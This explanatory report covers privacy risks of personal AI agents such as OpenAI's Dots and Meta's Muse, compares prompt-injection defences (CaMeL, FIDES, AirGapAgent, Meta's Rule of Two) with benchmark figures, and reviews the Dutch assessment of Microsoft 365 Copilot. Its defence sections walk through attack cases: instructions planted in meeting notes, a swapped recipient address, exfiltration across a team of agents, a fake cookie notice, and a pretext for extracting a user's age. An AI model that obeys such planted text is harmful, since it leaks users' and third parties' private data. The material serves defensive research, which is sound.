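Each assistant, which OpenAI calls a dot, starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its user. When it has no assigned work, it does what OpenAI calls "proactive research", looking through connected apps with read-only tools. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) describes an early tester whose dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication. It prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. Read-only access doesn't determine where the information can go afterwards, as in Shane Mac's case.

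Dots can also sign in to websites that have no connector, using a remote browser described in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The browser runs on OpenAI's computers and shares no cookies, history or saved passwords with the user's own. When the agent reaches a login page, it pauses, and a separate model checks the page for signs of phishing. The user then types the password into a form that sends it straight to the remote browser, without showing it to the model. Since 2 December, a dot can instead use a saved login from a password manager with the user's approval, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

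The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the site's cookies in ChatGPT's settings. Like the tokens stolen from Drift, a session works without the password, so a dot signed in to a patient portal can read test results even if it never saw the user's login details. Notebookcheck adds that the session is now stored where the user can't see it, and remains there while their laptop is shut.

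### What an approval prompt covers

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. If the bill arrives by email and the user connected the mailbox weeks ago, the dot can find the bill and read the messages around it during its background research.

If the dot needs the provider's website, it asks before opening the site for the first time, then asks the user to sign in. It should ask again before accepting a new contract, because OpenAI designed it to seek confirmation for steps that are hard to undo or that create a financial or legal commitment. For the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money, the user has to take over. If the session is still active when the dot returns to the site next month, the user doesn't have to sign in again.

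The user has decided which accounts the dot can enter and which commitments it can make, but not what it reads in those accounts. The dot may also disclose information while searching for a better deal. OpenAI states that web searches may draw on information from the conversation where a connected source permits it. A search for cheaper broadband might include the user's postcode and current provider, and one for health insurance could include a diagnosis.

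Users can turn off many of the approval prompts. For websites, they can have ChatGPT check each address and ask only about suspicious ones, or they can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. For connected apps, the options include approving a single action, future low-risk actions on the same account or, for some personal accounts, all supported actions. Muse carries out lower-risk tasks without asking again once the user has authorised them.

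People have good reasons to loosen these settings. An agent that waits for permission at every step will get little done overnight, and someone who sees dozens of prompts a day will probably stop reading them. The problem is how the companies define low risk. Both give special treatment to actions that involve money or are hard to reverse, but a short reply to a colleague that involves no money or commitment can still disclose why the user was at a clinic on Thursday.

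Such a disclosure is hard to undo, so a strict reading of OpenAI's rule would require the dot to ask first. But to do that, it has to recognize that the detail is private, which agents often fail to do. Meta's rule that Muse asks before sending email applies whether or not the agent recognizes private details, so a user who reads the whole message has a chance to catch the sentence about the clinic.

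OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists two more safeguards: Custom Rules, which let users set their own preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. A user could, for example, require the dot to ask before messaging anyone at work. OpenAI accepts that prompt injection may still lead a dot to do something unwanted. Xcelcor sensibly advises starting with a website where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later.

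### What the companies keep

Dots give users less control over memory than ChatGPT does. A dot and ChatGPT share memories, but users can't view, change or delete the dot's memories individually, so they have no direct way to check whether it has stored a diagnosis or to remove it. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but doesn't delete the memories the dot already has, Xcelcor reports. Users can see the steps a dot took in each task on an activity page.

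On personal plans, when the setting that lets OpenAI train on conversations is on, it also covers a dot's actions and data from connected apps, though some sources, such as Google's, have tighter restrictions. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but it has turned Dots on for eligible Enterprise workspaces since 18 November unless an administrator opts out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Some employers may therefore already have personal agents without ever having discussed them.

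Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, tbreak reports. Users would want to know whether "conversations" includes the emails and bank statements that Muse reads while doing a task. Techlicious reports that Meta plans a more secure version, Muse Confidential VM, with end-to-end encryption. Until it is released, users presumably have to rely on Meta's rules, not encryption, to keep the company from accessing their data.

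### One careless user or one large target

A mistake in an OpenClaw set-up normally exposes one person and the people who write to them. A hosted service has professional staff to prevent such mistakes, but a failure in a shared system could expose every user.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people each run their own agent and 1% of them, or 1,000 people, suffer a break-in each year. If they all used one company instead, and an intruder had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of reaching all their data, there would be an average of 100 victims a year. Nearly every year would have none, but a successful break-in would affect all 100,000 people at once. An ordinary user may therefore be safer with the company, even though a thief has much more reason to attack it than any one person's agent.

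Separate virtual machines reduce the risk that one break-in exposes every user. Meta says Muse's virtual machines are built so that no other user's agent can reach them. That guards against the kind of mix-up that affected Asana, but gives less assurance against an intruder who gets into the systems that manage all the machines.

A careful expert can make a self-run agent safer. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists the protections OpenAI uses for such agents internally, including a sandbox, automatic review, a distinct identity for the agent and monitoring. Few people would set all of this up at home for a task like sorting email. For someone who can, a self-run agent with a local model and one or two narrow connections avoids a central data store. Most people would be better off with a hosted agent, if they connect only what a task needs.

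### The case against broad access

Few complaints or regulators' findings about Muse or Dots have appeared so far, which is unsurprising because both products are only two or three months old. Critics of Muse mainly cite Meta's past. tbreak mentions a 2011 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, a $5 billion settlement in 2019 and later disputes over whether Meta had complied. Fast Company Middle East notes that Meta's main business depends on collecting personal data for advertising. None of this shows that Muse misuses data, but it is relevant to how far users should trust promises they can't check.

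The campaign group Privacy International raised a broader objection before Dots existed. Its *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examines an earlier OpenAI agent that could read a user's calendar and email. The group warns that companies will store such data beyond the user's reach, and asks what happens to the data of the user's family and employer. It also questions OpenAI's claim that "you're always in control", a phrase OpenAI later used as a heading in *Introducing dots*.

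OpenAI's safeguards partly address this by letting a user refuse a purchase, pause a dot, disconnect an app and inspect past tasks. These controls give users much more power over a dot's actions than over the information it stores, and the memories that nobody can inspect are close to what Privacy International feared.

Broad access also makes the product useful. OpenAI describes a dot that finds a television on sale for $300 less than its user paid, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request after the user approves. It can do this only if it has access to a record of the purchase, and a user who had to point it to the receipt would already have remembered to check the price. Similarly, an agent that can read only what its user hands over would never find the forgotten invoice. Giving an agent broad access in return for this help can be reasonable when the documents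 are a person's own receipts and bills.

### People who never connected anything

An agent with access to a mailbox can also expose information about the people who write to its user. Another of OpenAI's examples is a dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts. Suppose one volunteer has told only the organiser, and only to help plan the shifts, that she can't do Tuesdays because of dialysis. The dot reads her message, may keep the reason in a memory that the organiser can't see, and could repeat it to the other volunteers when explaining the new rota.

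She was not asked to approve anything, has no settings page, and may not know that the organiser uses an agent. The organiser gave every approval. If the agent runs on a hosted service, the company may hold her message through several of her friends' accounts, even if she avoids its products herself.

Spam filters have examined people's email for decades, but a filter only sorts the volunteer's message, whereas a dot could bring up her dialysis in a later task. By the standard of contextual integrity, using her message to fix the rota is close to what she expected, but keeping her diagnosis for other purposes is not.

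The organiser can do more to protect the volunteer's privacy than she can. He could connect the event's calendar but not his mailbox, or give the agent a separate email address that volunteers know it reads. Either way, he would lose some of the unprompted help that OpenAI advertises. With OpenClaw, he alone decides, and the volunteer would have no company to complain to if he got it wrong.

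## CaMeL and other designs that limit where private data can flow

A bot that rearranges volunteers' shifts keeps a diagnosis private only if its model recognises that it should. Some researchers would rather have ordinary software protect such data. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". A language model still plans the work, but a separate program tracks each piece of data and checks where it is going before any tool runs.

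### Sending Bob a document

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the design with an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes.

CaMeL gives this request to a planning model, which never sees the notes. The model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

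```
notes    = find_recent_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The quarantined model is a second language model that reads untrusted text and answers questions about it. It has no tools, and the planning model never receives its answers.

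An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It gives every value labels, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. These labels carry over, so an address taken from the notes keeps the label of the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes as a Python function that inspects the call and its labels, then allows or denies the call. An email policy might require that every recipient of an attachment already has permission to read it.

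Suppose an attacker edits the notes to include an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to an outside address. The planning model wrote its program without reading the notes, and the program has no step that forwards an inbox, so the instruction has no effect.

The attacker might instead trick the quarantined model into giving the attacker's address as Bob's. The program would then run as planned and email the document to the attacker. Willison's Dual LLM pattern, proposed in 2023, separates the two models in the same way but fails here because it doesn't track data. CaMeL stops the transfer at the program's last line, because the address came from an untrusted file and the owner of the address has no permission to read the document. The interpreter can refuse to send the email or ask the user.

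An attacker could also leave Bob's address unchanged and replace the document's name with that of a salary spreadsheet. The policy would still block the email unless Bob was already allowed to read the spreadsheet.

The design can also keep private data from the planning model's provider. Because the planning model sees only the request, a large hosted model could write the program while a smaller quarantined model, running on the user's own computer, reads the notes.

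### Fewer successful attacks, fewer finished tasks

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. The data contains hidden instructions meant to make the agent do something else. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared several models with and without CaMeL on three groups of AgentDojo tasks, using a fixed set of attacks.

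| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but two of the three models completed fewer than half as many tasks. In a test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

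CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 seconds without a defence. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured 165 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 with Llama 3.3 70B. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens, more than twice as many as either of two other designs that restrict tools. All these papers except *AutoDojo* propose rival defences, which gave the researchers little reason to tune CaMeL well, but the differences are so large that poor tuning probably doesn't explain all of them.

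The lost tasks fail mainly because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any data. If a user asks an assistant to do everything on today's to-do list, the model can't write steps for jobs it hasn't read. An ordinary agent would read the list and then decide what to do.

CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

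### Gaps between agents and between branches

CaMeL was designed for one agent, but many products now divide work among several. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, built a system in which a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent each ran CaMeL. They asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

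The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted data. It then wrote the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent sent Julie the summary and emailed a copy to the attacker. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data separately, so the receiving agent's planning model gets only the instructions.

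They also adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of the five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies for these tests. The results therefore show that untrusted text rarely added new steps to a plan, but the researchers didn't test the check that would have protected Bob's document.

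These designs can also leak private data through an agent's choices. Suppose a plan says to book a long appointment if a medical letter mentions surgery, and a short one otherwise. Anyone who sees the appointment's length can infer whether the letter mentions surgery, even though the booking contains none of the letter's words. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind, and multi-CaMeL has the same weakness.

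CaMeL is even harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to these agents, but its plans had to include steps, written in advance, for cookie notices, failed clicks and much else. The plans averaged 213 lines, compared with about 52 on AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

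A policy can check an email's recipient, but the coordinates of a click don't show whether it will submit a medical form or close an advert. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advert, and an agent followed a legitimate branch of its plan to the attacker's website. Personal agents that sign in to websites, such as Muse and Dots, do much of their work by clicking through web pages.

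### FIDES: labels on everything the planner reads

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner work step by step. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether it comes from a trusted source. When an agent combines two documents, only people who may read both can receive the result. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev the other, the permitted readers of a joint summary are

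$$\{\text{Ana, Ben, Cara}\}\cap\{\text{Ben, Cara, Dev}\}=\{\text{Ben, Cara}\}.$$

Trust works the other way round, so one untrusted source makes the whole combination untrusted.

If the planner reads a stranger's email, everything it does next counts as influenced by that email, and the software blocks consequential actions such as payments. FIDES avoids this where it can by keeping the email in a variable that the planner can pass along unread. When the planner's next step depends on the content, a quarantined model can read the email and return an answer of limited size. For example, to decide whether to create a calendar event, the planner might receive only a "yes" or "no" on whether the email asks for a meeting. An attacker can still make that answer wrong, but can't fit a new instruction into it.

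Short answers could also help the organiser whose volunteer has dialysis on Tuesdays. A strict rule would stop the agent from sending the other volunteers anything derived from her message, including the new rota. A rule that released only "available" or "not available" would let the agent send the rota without revealing her diagnosis. But someone has to decide which questions are safe, because even a yes-or-no answer to "Is she ill?" would reveal her illness.

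Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each version completed without attacks.

| Setting | Unprotected agent | Same agent with flow rules | FIDES with flow rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
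| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Keeping data in variables reversed part of the drop in task completion that the rules had caused, except in travel, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many banking tasks failed because they required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent when the file is untrusted.

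The perfect security score depended on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company would have to label its data without knowing where the attacks would come from.

Like CaMeL, FIDES doesn't prevent a recipient from inferring private information from the agent's choices. It normally checks tool calls but not replies to the user, although Costa and colleagues note that it could check replies too. A product like Copilot would need that check, since one of the ReLeak attacks sent data out through an image address in a reply.

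### AirGapAgent: data the agent never receives

The designs so far let an agent hold private data and restrict where it goes. AirGapAgent, a Google design (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), withholds from the agent any data the task doesn't need. It addresses the risk that an outsider negotiating with the assistant, such as a restaurant's booking system, could invent a reason for needing more information. In one of the paper's examples, the outsider says that aliens have invaded and will attack unless the assistant reveals the user's age.

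AirGapAgent uses a model called a minimiser, which reads the user's task and all the user's data before the conversation starts, and picks out what the task requires. A different model then talks to the outsider. If $t$ is the task, $U$ the user's data, $q$ the outsider's question and $M$ the minimiser, an ordinary assistant answers from $(q,t,U)$, while AirGapAgent answers from

$$(q,\;t,\;M(t,U)).$$

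The question $q$ doesn't appear inside $M$, so nothing the outsider writes can affect which data the minimiser releases. If the restaurant has a good reason to ask about something else, the assistant can refer the request to the user.

The researchers tested this with invented user profiles that included health details and religious beliefs. Under attack, an ordinary assistant using Gemini Ultra protected 45.2% of the information it should have withheld, while AirGapAgent protected 96.7%. With GPT-4, the figures were 31.4% and 86.8%. AirGapAgent also withheld some necessary information. Without an attack, it reduced the share of appropriate questions that the Gemini assistant answered correctly from 98.9% to 88.7%.

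These models are now old, and each profile was a tidy list of 26 facts. An inbox is much harder to divide, because one email can contain both the time of a meeting and the reason someone will miss it. The minimiser also needs a precise task. When the researchers gave it only a broad category such as "health" or "recommendations", the share of private information protected fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without a deceptive question.

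### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for developers and needs no new software. It covers three properties an agent may have: it can process untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Meta says an agent should have at most two of these in any session until someone can reliably detect prompt injection. If an agent needs all three, Meta says a person or another reliable check should approve what it does.

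The rule is based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers harmful actions that don't send data out. An email assistant could satisfy it by reading only messages from trusted senders, or by asking the user to approve any reply to an untrusted recipient. Muse has all three properties, and its rule of asking before sending email fits Meta's advice.

Shane Mac's finance agent would have satisfied the rule without any approval step, because it read no text from strangers. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. A label allowing only Mac to read the bank data would have blocked the post to his company's channel, even if the agent didn't notice its error.

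| Design | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan, and data can't go directly to people the policies exclude | Correct labels and policies, and software that tracks every dependency |
| FIDES | Untrusted text can't set off consequential actions, and data can't go directly to people the rules exclude | Correct labels, and care over which short answers the rules release |
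| AirGapAgent | An outsider can't extract data that the conversing model never received | A language model's judgment of what the task needs |
| Rule of Two | A hidden instruction can't complete a theft while one of the three properties is missing | Developers who identify the properties correctly, and people who read what they approve |

CaMeL and FIDES have the strongest guarantees, because ordinary software enforces them whatever the model does. AirGapAgent has no such guarantee for the minimiser's choices, but it is the only one of the four designs that takes into account what the information is for.

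### How well models now resist on their own

Most companies instead rely on training models to ignore hidden instructions and on detectors that look for them. The results have improved quickly. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. VentureBeat reports that the browser figure for the earlier Opus 4.8 was about 31% before additional safeguards. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI reported a rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol on instructions hidden in content, compared with about 0.05% on direct attacks by the user.

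| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt, model alone | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt, with safeguards | 2.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions | 3.77% |
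| GPT-5.5 | AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents | 36.1% |

The tests differ too much to rank the companies. Some allow one attempt and others allow many, and the security firm Gray Swan's attackers may be more persistent than those in a fixed benchmark. Anthropic says its later Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of hidden instructions.

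A score of zero also doesn't prove that a system is safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues found no successful attacks on GPT-5.5 in 949 attempts, even without CaMeL, but they warn that stronger attacks might succeed. They cite a large public competition in which at least some attacks worked on every leading model tested. Researchers have also defeated many detectors by adapting their attacks to each one. Even a low success rate matters when an attacker can send the same email to many people. If one attack in a thousand works, 10,000 emails would produce about ten thefts.

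CaMeL therefore reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.5 completed, and it prevented none of the benchmark's attacks because they already failed without it. It did give a reason to expect that new attacks would also fail. That matters much more for an assistant that handles medical records or payments than for one that looks up train times. A model trained to resist strangers' instructions may also overshare private data when nobody attacks it, and rules on where data can flow can partly address this.

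### From research designs to products

Makers of major chatbots don't appear to have announced products built on CaMeL or FIDES, but current advice to companies takes a similar approach. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

Research in 2026 has concentrated on making the designs more practical. Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's program before any tool runs. Their software turns it into a map of every path the program could take, then tests rules such as

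$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send message}\Rightarrow\text{recipient trusted}),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path". If a path breaks the rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries again. An assistant can thus reject an unsafe plan before it opens a private file. Because the map includes some paths that would never occur, the check may also reject safe plans. *SPA* (2026) extends flow control to agents that persist from one request to the next, as personal agents do.

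Security and flexibility still conflict in these designs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an agent may have good reasons to follow instructions in an outside document or release selected sensitive information, and strict rules can prevent both. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) describes designs that openly sacrifice an agent's ability to do any task. A company could offer an assistant that only files expenses and protect it well, but a personal agent advertised as able to do almost anything is much harder to fit into a fixed plan.

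### Flows that the rules allow

Even perfect enforcement would permit some privacy breaches. A list of readers specifies who may see a document but not for what purpose. For example, a manager may be entitled to read an employee's sick note to arrange cover. If the assistant later mentions the illness in a draft performance review for the same manager, the policy would allow it because the manager is a permitted reader. In terms of contextual integrity, the labels capture the recipient but not the conditions under which the information was shared. AirGapAgent might leave the sick note out of the review, but only if its minimiser correctly determined that the task didn't require it.

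Labels can also be wrong. If software copies them from existing permissions, a redundancy plan in a folder open to the whole company will be labelled as readable by everyone there, and CaMeL would allow the same disclosure as Copilot. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) suggests that the people the data describes could set the labels, or that software could infer them from contacts and access lists. The volunteer on dialysis would probably choose a better label than the organiser's software would.

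Rules that limit where data can flow do little to protect people whom a chatbot profiles from public pages. Every page is open to everyone and the person asking is the authorised user, so the combined profile's label allows the system to release it.

When a rule would block something useful, CaMeL and the Rule of Two both rely on the user to approve it. Bob may have asked for the document because he doesn't have access to it, so an honest request can produce the same warning as a theft. Willison worries that people who see too many warnings will approve everything, and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. To catch a theft, the user has to notice that the address in the warning isn't Bob's, which is difficult if they asked the assistant to look up Bob's address.

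## The Dutch privacy assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024–2026

A university can investigate Microsoft 365 Copilot before using it, ask Microsoft for changes and refuse to switch it on, even though it can't rebuild the product around CaMeL's labels. Dutch universities and ministries did this jointly from 2024 to 2026. Their advisers first recommended against using Copilot, then accepted cautious use after Microsoft made concessions.

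European law requires an organisation to analyse the risks in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The duty falls on the organisation that decides what the data is for, which here means the university or ministry, not Microsoft. Two bodies that negotiate with software suppliers arranged a shared assessment: SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, and SLM Rijk, a team in the Ministry of Justice that deals with Microsoft, Google and Amazon for central government. The consultancy Privacy Company carried out the investigation.

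Each institution still has to assess its own plans, as Microsoft's public sector lead notes (de Ranitz, in *Microsoft Update*). A university that uses Copilot to draft lecture notes takes different risks from one that uses it to summarise disciplinary files, and a shared assessment can't establish how each university will use Copilot.

### How the assessors tested it

The assessors examined the paid education version, which can search a user's mail and the institution's internal documents. They considered only staff and adult students, because Microsoft didn't offer the licence to minors, according to VO Council's *SURF raadt gebruik van Microsoft 365 Copilot vooralsnog af vanwege privacyrisico’s* (2024). The Dutch IT news site Computable reports that they tested Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook and described the results in 213 pages.

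They also intercepted the data that the software sent to Microsoft. This included telemetry, or automatic reports on how someone uses a program, such as which button they pressed and when. In the tests for a 2025 update, they found 208 types of telemetry event, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*.

When a tester asks Copilot to summarise a letter, the intercepted traffic shows what leaves the tester's computer, but not what Microsoft keeps. To find that out, the tester can make an access request, which is a person's right under European law to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. The assessors can compare the reply with the traffic, then read Microsoft's terms to see how long it may keep the data and how it may use them. SLM and SURF reported the problems they found to Microsoft and suggested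 remedies.

### Four high risks in December 2024

SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo of 18 December, reported four high risks and attributed them mainly to Microsoft's lack of transparency about personal data. IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, describes each risk and the measures the assessors recommended.

When employees asked Microsoft what data it held about their use of Copilot, its replies were incomplete and hard to understand, and an organisation needed an expensive licence to retrieve the data easily. Privacy Company's *New DPIA for the Dutch government and universities on Microsoft Teams* had already found that Microsoft's access tool for administrators gave confusing results, and Microsoft had promised more help.

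Copilot could also produce wrong or incomplete information about people. The law requires personal data to be accurate, and someone can lose a job because of a false statement in a reference or case file. Microsoft puts a warning under every answer, but the assessors thought users were still too likely to miss errors, partly because the chat format encourages them to trust the answers too much. Microsoft claimed the answers were becoming more reliable but didn't share its measurements.

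Microsoft also had not explained enough about its "Responsible AI" filter, which blocks content it classifies as harmful. A filter can make an answer inaccurate by omitting relevant content. For example, if a university's complaints officer asks for a summary of a harassment case and the filter removes the abusive messages, the summary will understate what happened.

The other two risks concerned records of how people use Copilot. Microsoft's *Required service data* describes this information as necessary to provide its services and keep them secure and up to date. Microsoft collected the information regardless of the customer's diagnostic settings and hadn't documented exactly what it contained. The assessors couldn't tell whether it included parts of users' prompts.

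It was also unclear how long Microsoft kept these records. Formally, it could keep personal data for as long as someone remained a customer, plus 180 days, which could exceed ten years for a long-serving official. Some records were pseudonymised, with a code replacing the name, but this protects people less as the records accumulate. If the records show that a user works every Tuesday evening, was away from March to August and then changed departments, a colleague could probably identify them.

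SLM concluded that government bodies couldn't yet use Copilot in compliance with data protection law. SURF also advised against using it. Its member institutions could follow that advice by withholding permission, which staff and students needed to use Copilot (Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025)).

The advice still allowed some uses. SLM let existing pilots continue if they were small, well supervised and not aimed at processing personal data. IBD saw little or no risk in using Copilot to write a piece about an event for residents, but advised municipalities never to use it with medical or criminal records.

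SLM had also begun a wider assessment covering fundamental rights other than privacy, but stopped partway because the method did not suit general-purpose AI well. Assessors can ask whom a benefits algorithm might treat unfairly because it has a single purpose, whereas employees can use an assistant for many different tasks.

### Microsoft's promises

In December SLM complained that Microsoft had made no concrete commitments. Microsoft then made several, to be met by 4 April 2025, in a letter that Belghmidi published in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. Microsoft wrote that it hoped to enable SLM "to advise positively" on Copilot. The shared assessment had evidently given the Dutch buyers some bargaining power.

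Microsoft committed to keeping personal data in diagnostic records for no more than 18 months, except for security or legal reasons. It also promised more detail on the types of data it collected and a guide to reading its replies to access requests. It was less firm on accuracy, offering mainly to discuss standards and investigate ways for customers to evaluate Copilot's answers themselves.

According to de Ranitz, Microsoft believed it had addressed all four concerns before the deadline. De Ranitz also argued that customers share responsibility for accuracy and should teach staff that Copilot predicts text and must not replace their own decisions. That advice is reasonable, but a university can't decide how much checking a task needs without knowing how often Copilot gets personal details wrong.

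### Amber lights in September 2025

Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lowered all four ratings, two of them only to medium.

| High risk in December 2024 | Microsoft's response | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, confusing replies to access requests | Explained why some fields were empty | Low |
| Too little information about the data collected | Expanded its documentation | Low |
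| Inaccurate or incomplete personal data in answers | Announced changes to the user interface | Medium |
| Identification of people from long-kept records | Limited retention to 18 months | Medium |

Accuracy remained a problem in the tests. PPC Land reports that when the assessors asked about international data transfers, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles. All five referred to the same article, one of ten available in SharePoint, to which Copilot had attached false titles. The assessors also found made-up information about individuals.

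Microsoft planned to add "friction" to the interface, meaning features that prompt people to check an answer, but it hadn't introduced them and the details were confidential. It had also added a second filter, called Workplace Harms, which it said stops Copilot from evaluating employees based on their workplace messages. Employees might welcome a filter that stops Copilot from telling a manager who seems least motivated. But Microsoft had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose, and customers couldn't turn it off or adjust it, so they had little way of knowing when it had removed something they needed.

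The retention limit was a clearer improvement. Microsoft could previously have kept a record from the first day of a ten-year job for about ten and a half years. Under the new limit, it had to delete the record after 18 months, apart from the exceptions, though the assessors still considered this excessive. A customer could shorten the period by deleting the user's account, but that is impractical while the person still works there.

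Privacy Company rated nine risks as low, but only if institutions took the recommended precautions. These included writing a policy on generative AI, monitoring the quality of work done with Copilot and blocking its access to Bing. SURF also asked institutions to send it copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data.

The advice on Bing depends on Microsoft's legal role. For most of Copilot's work, Microsoft is a "processor", which handles data on the customer's behalf for agreed purposes. For Bing it is a "controller", which decides for itself how to use the data, including for commercial purposes. Blocking Bing reduces this privacy risk, but IBD warns that it also makes Copilot's answers less accurate because they rely on older information.

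Microsoft (2025) announced the result under the heading "SLM and SURF advise responsible adoption", while SURF itself advised restraint. Both descriptions fit the ratings, but an institution that read only Microsoft's heading could easily underestimate how much work it had to do.

### The reassessment of May 2026

SURF had planned to reassess Copilot after six months, and Privacy Company warned that the medium risks could return to high if Microsoft did too little. On 27 May 2026, after eight months of further work, Microsoft reported that the latest reassessment had left both the advice and the two medium risks unchanged (Kimmijser (2026), in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*).

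Microsoft replied to the concern about retention by saying that diagnostic data "does not include customer data". This only partly answers the assessors, because someone could identify an employee from a long record of when and how they worked, even if it contained none of their documents. Microsoft also said it believed that organisations could use Copilot lawfully, which is its opinion, not one of the assessors' ratings.

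Institutions have since made different choices. The University of Twente announced a pilot for 250 staff in September 2026, although SURF still saw some privacy risks (Kuipers, 2026, *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*). Henk Swaters, the university's chief information security officer, pointed out that many employees already used AI tools the university didn't provide. He thought it better to offer one with safeguards than to hold staff back.

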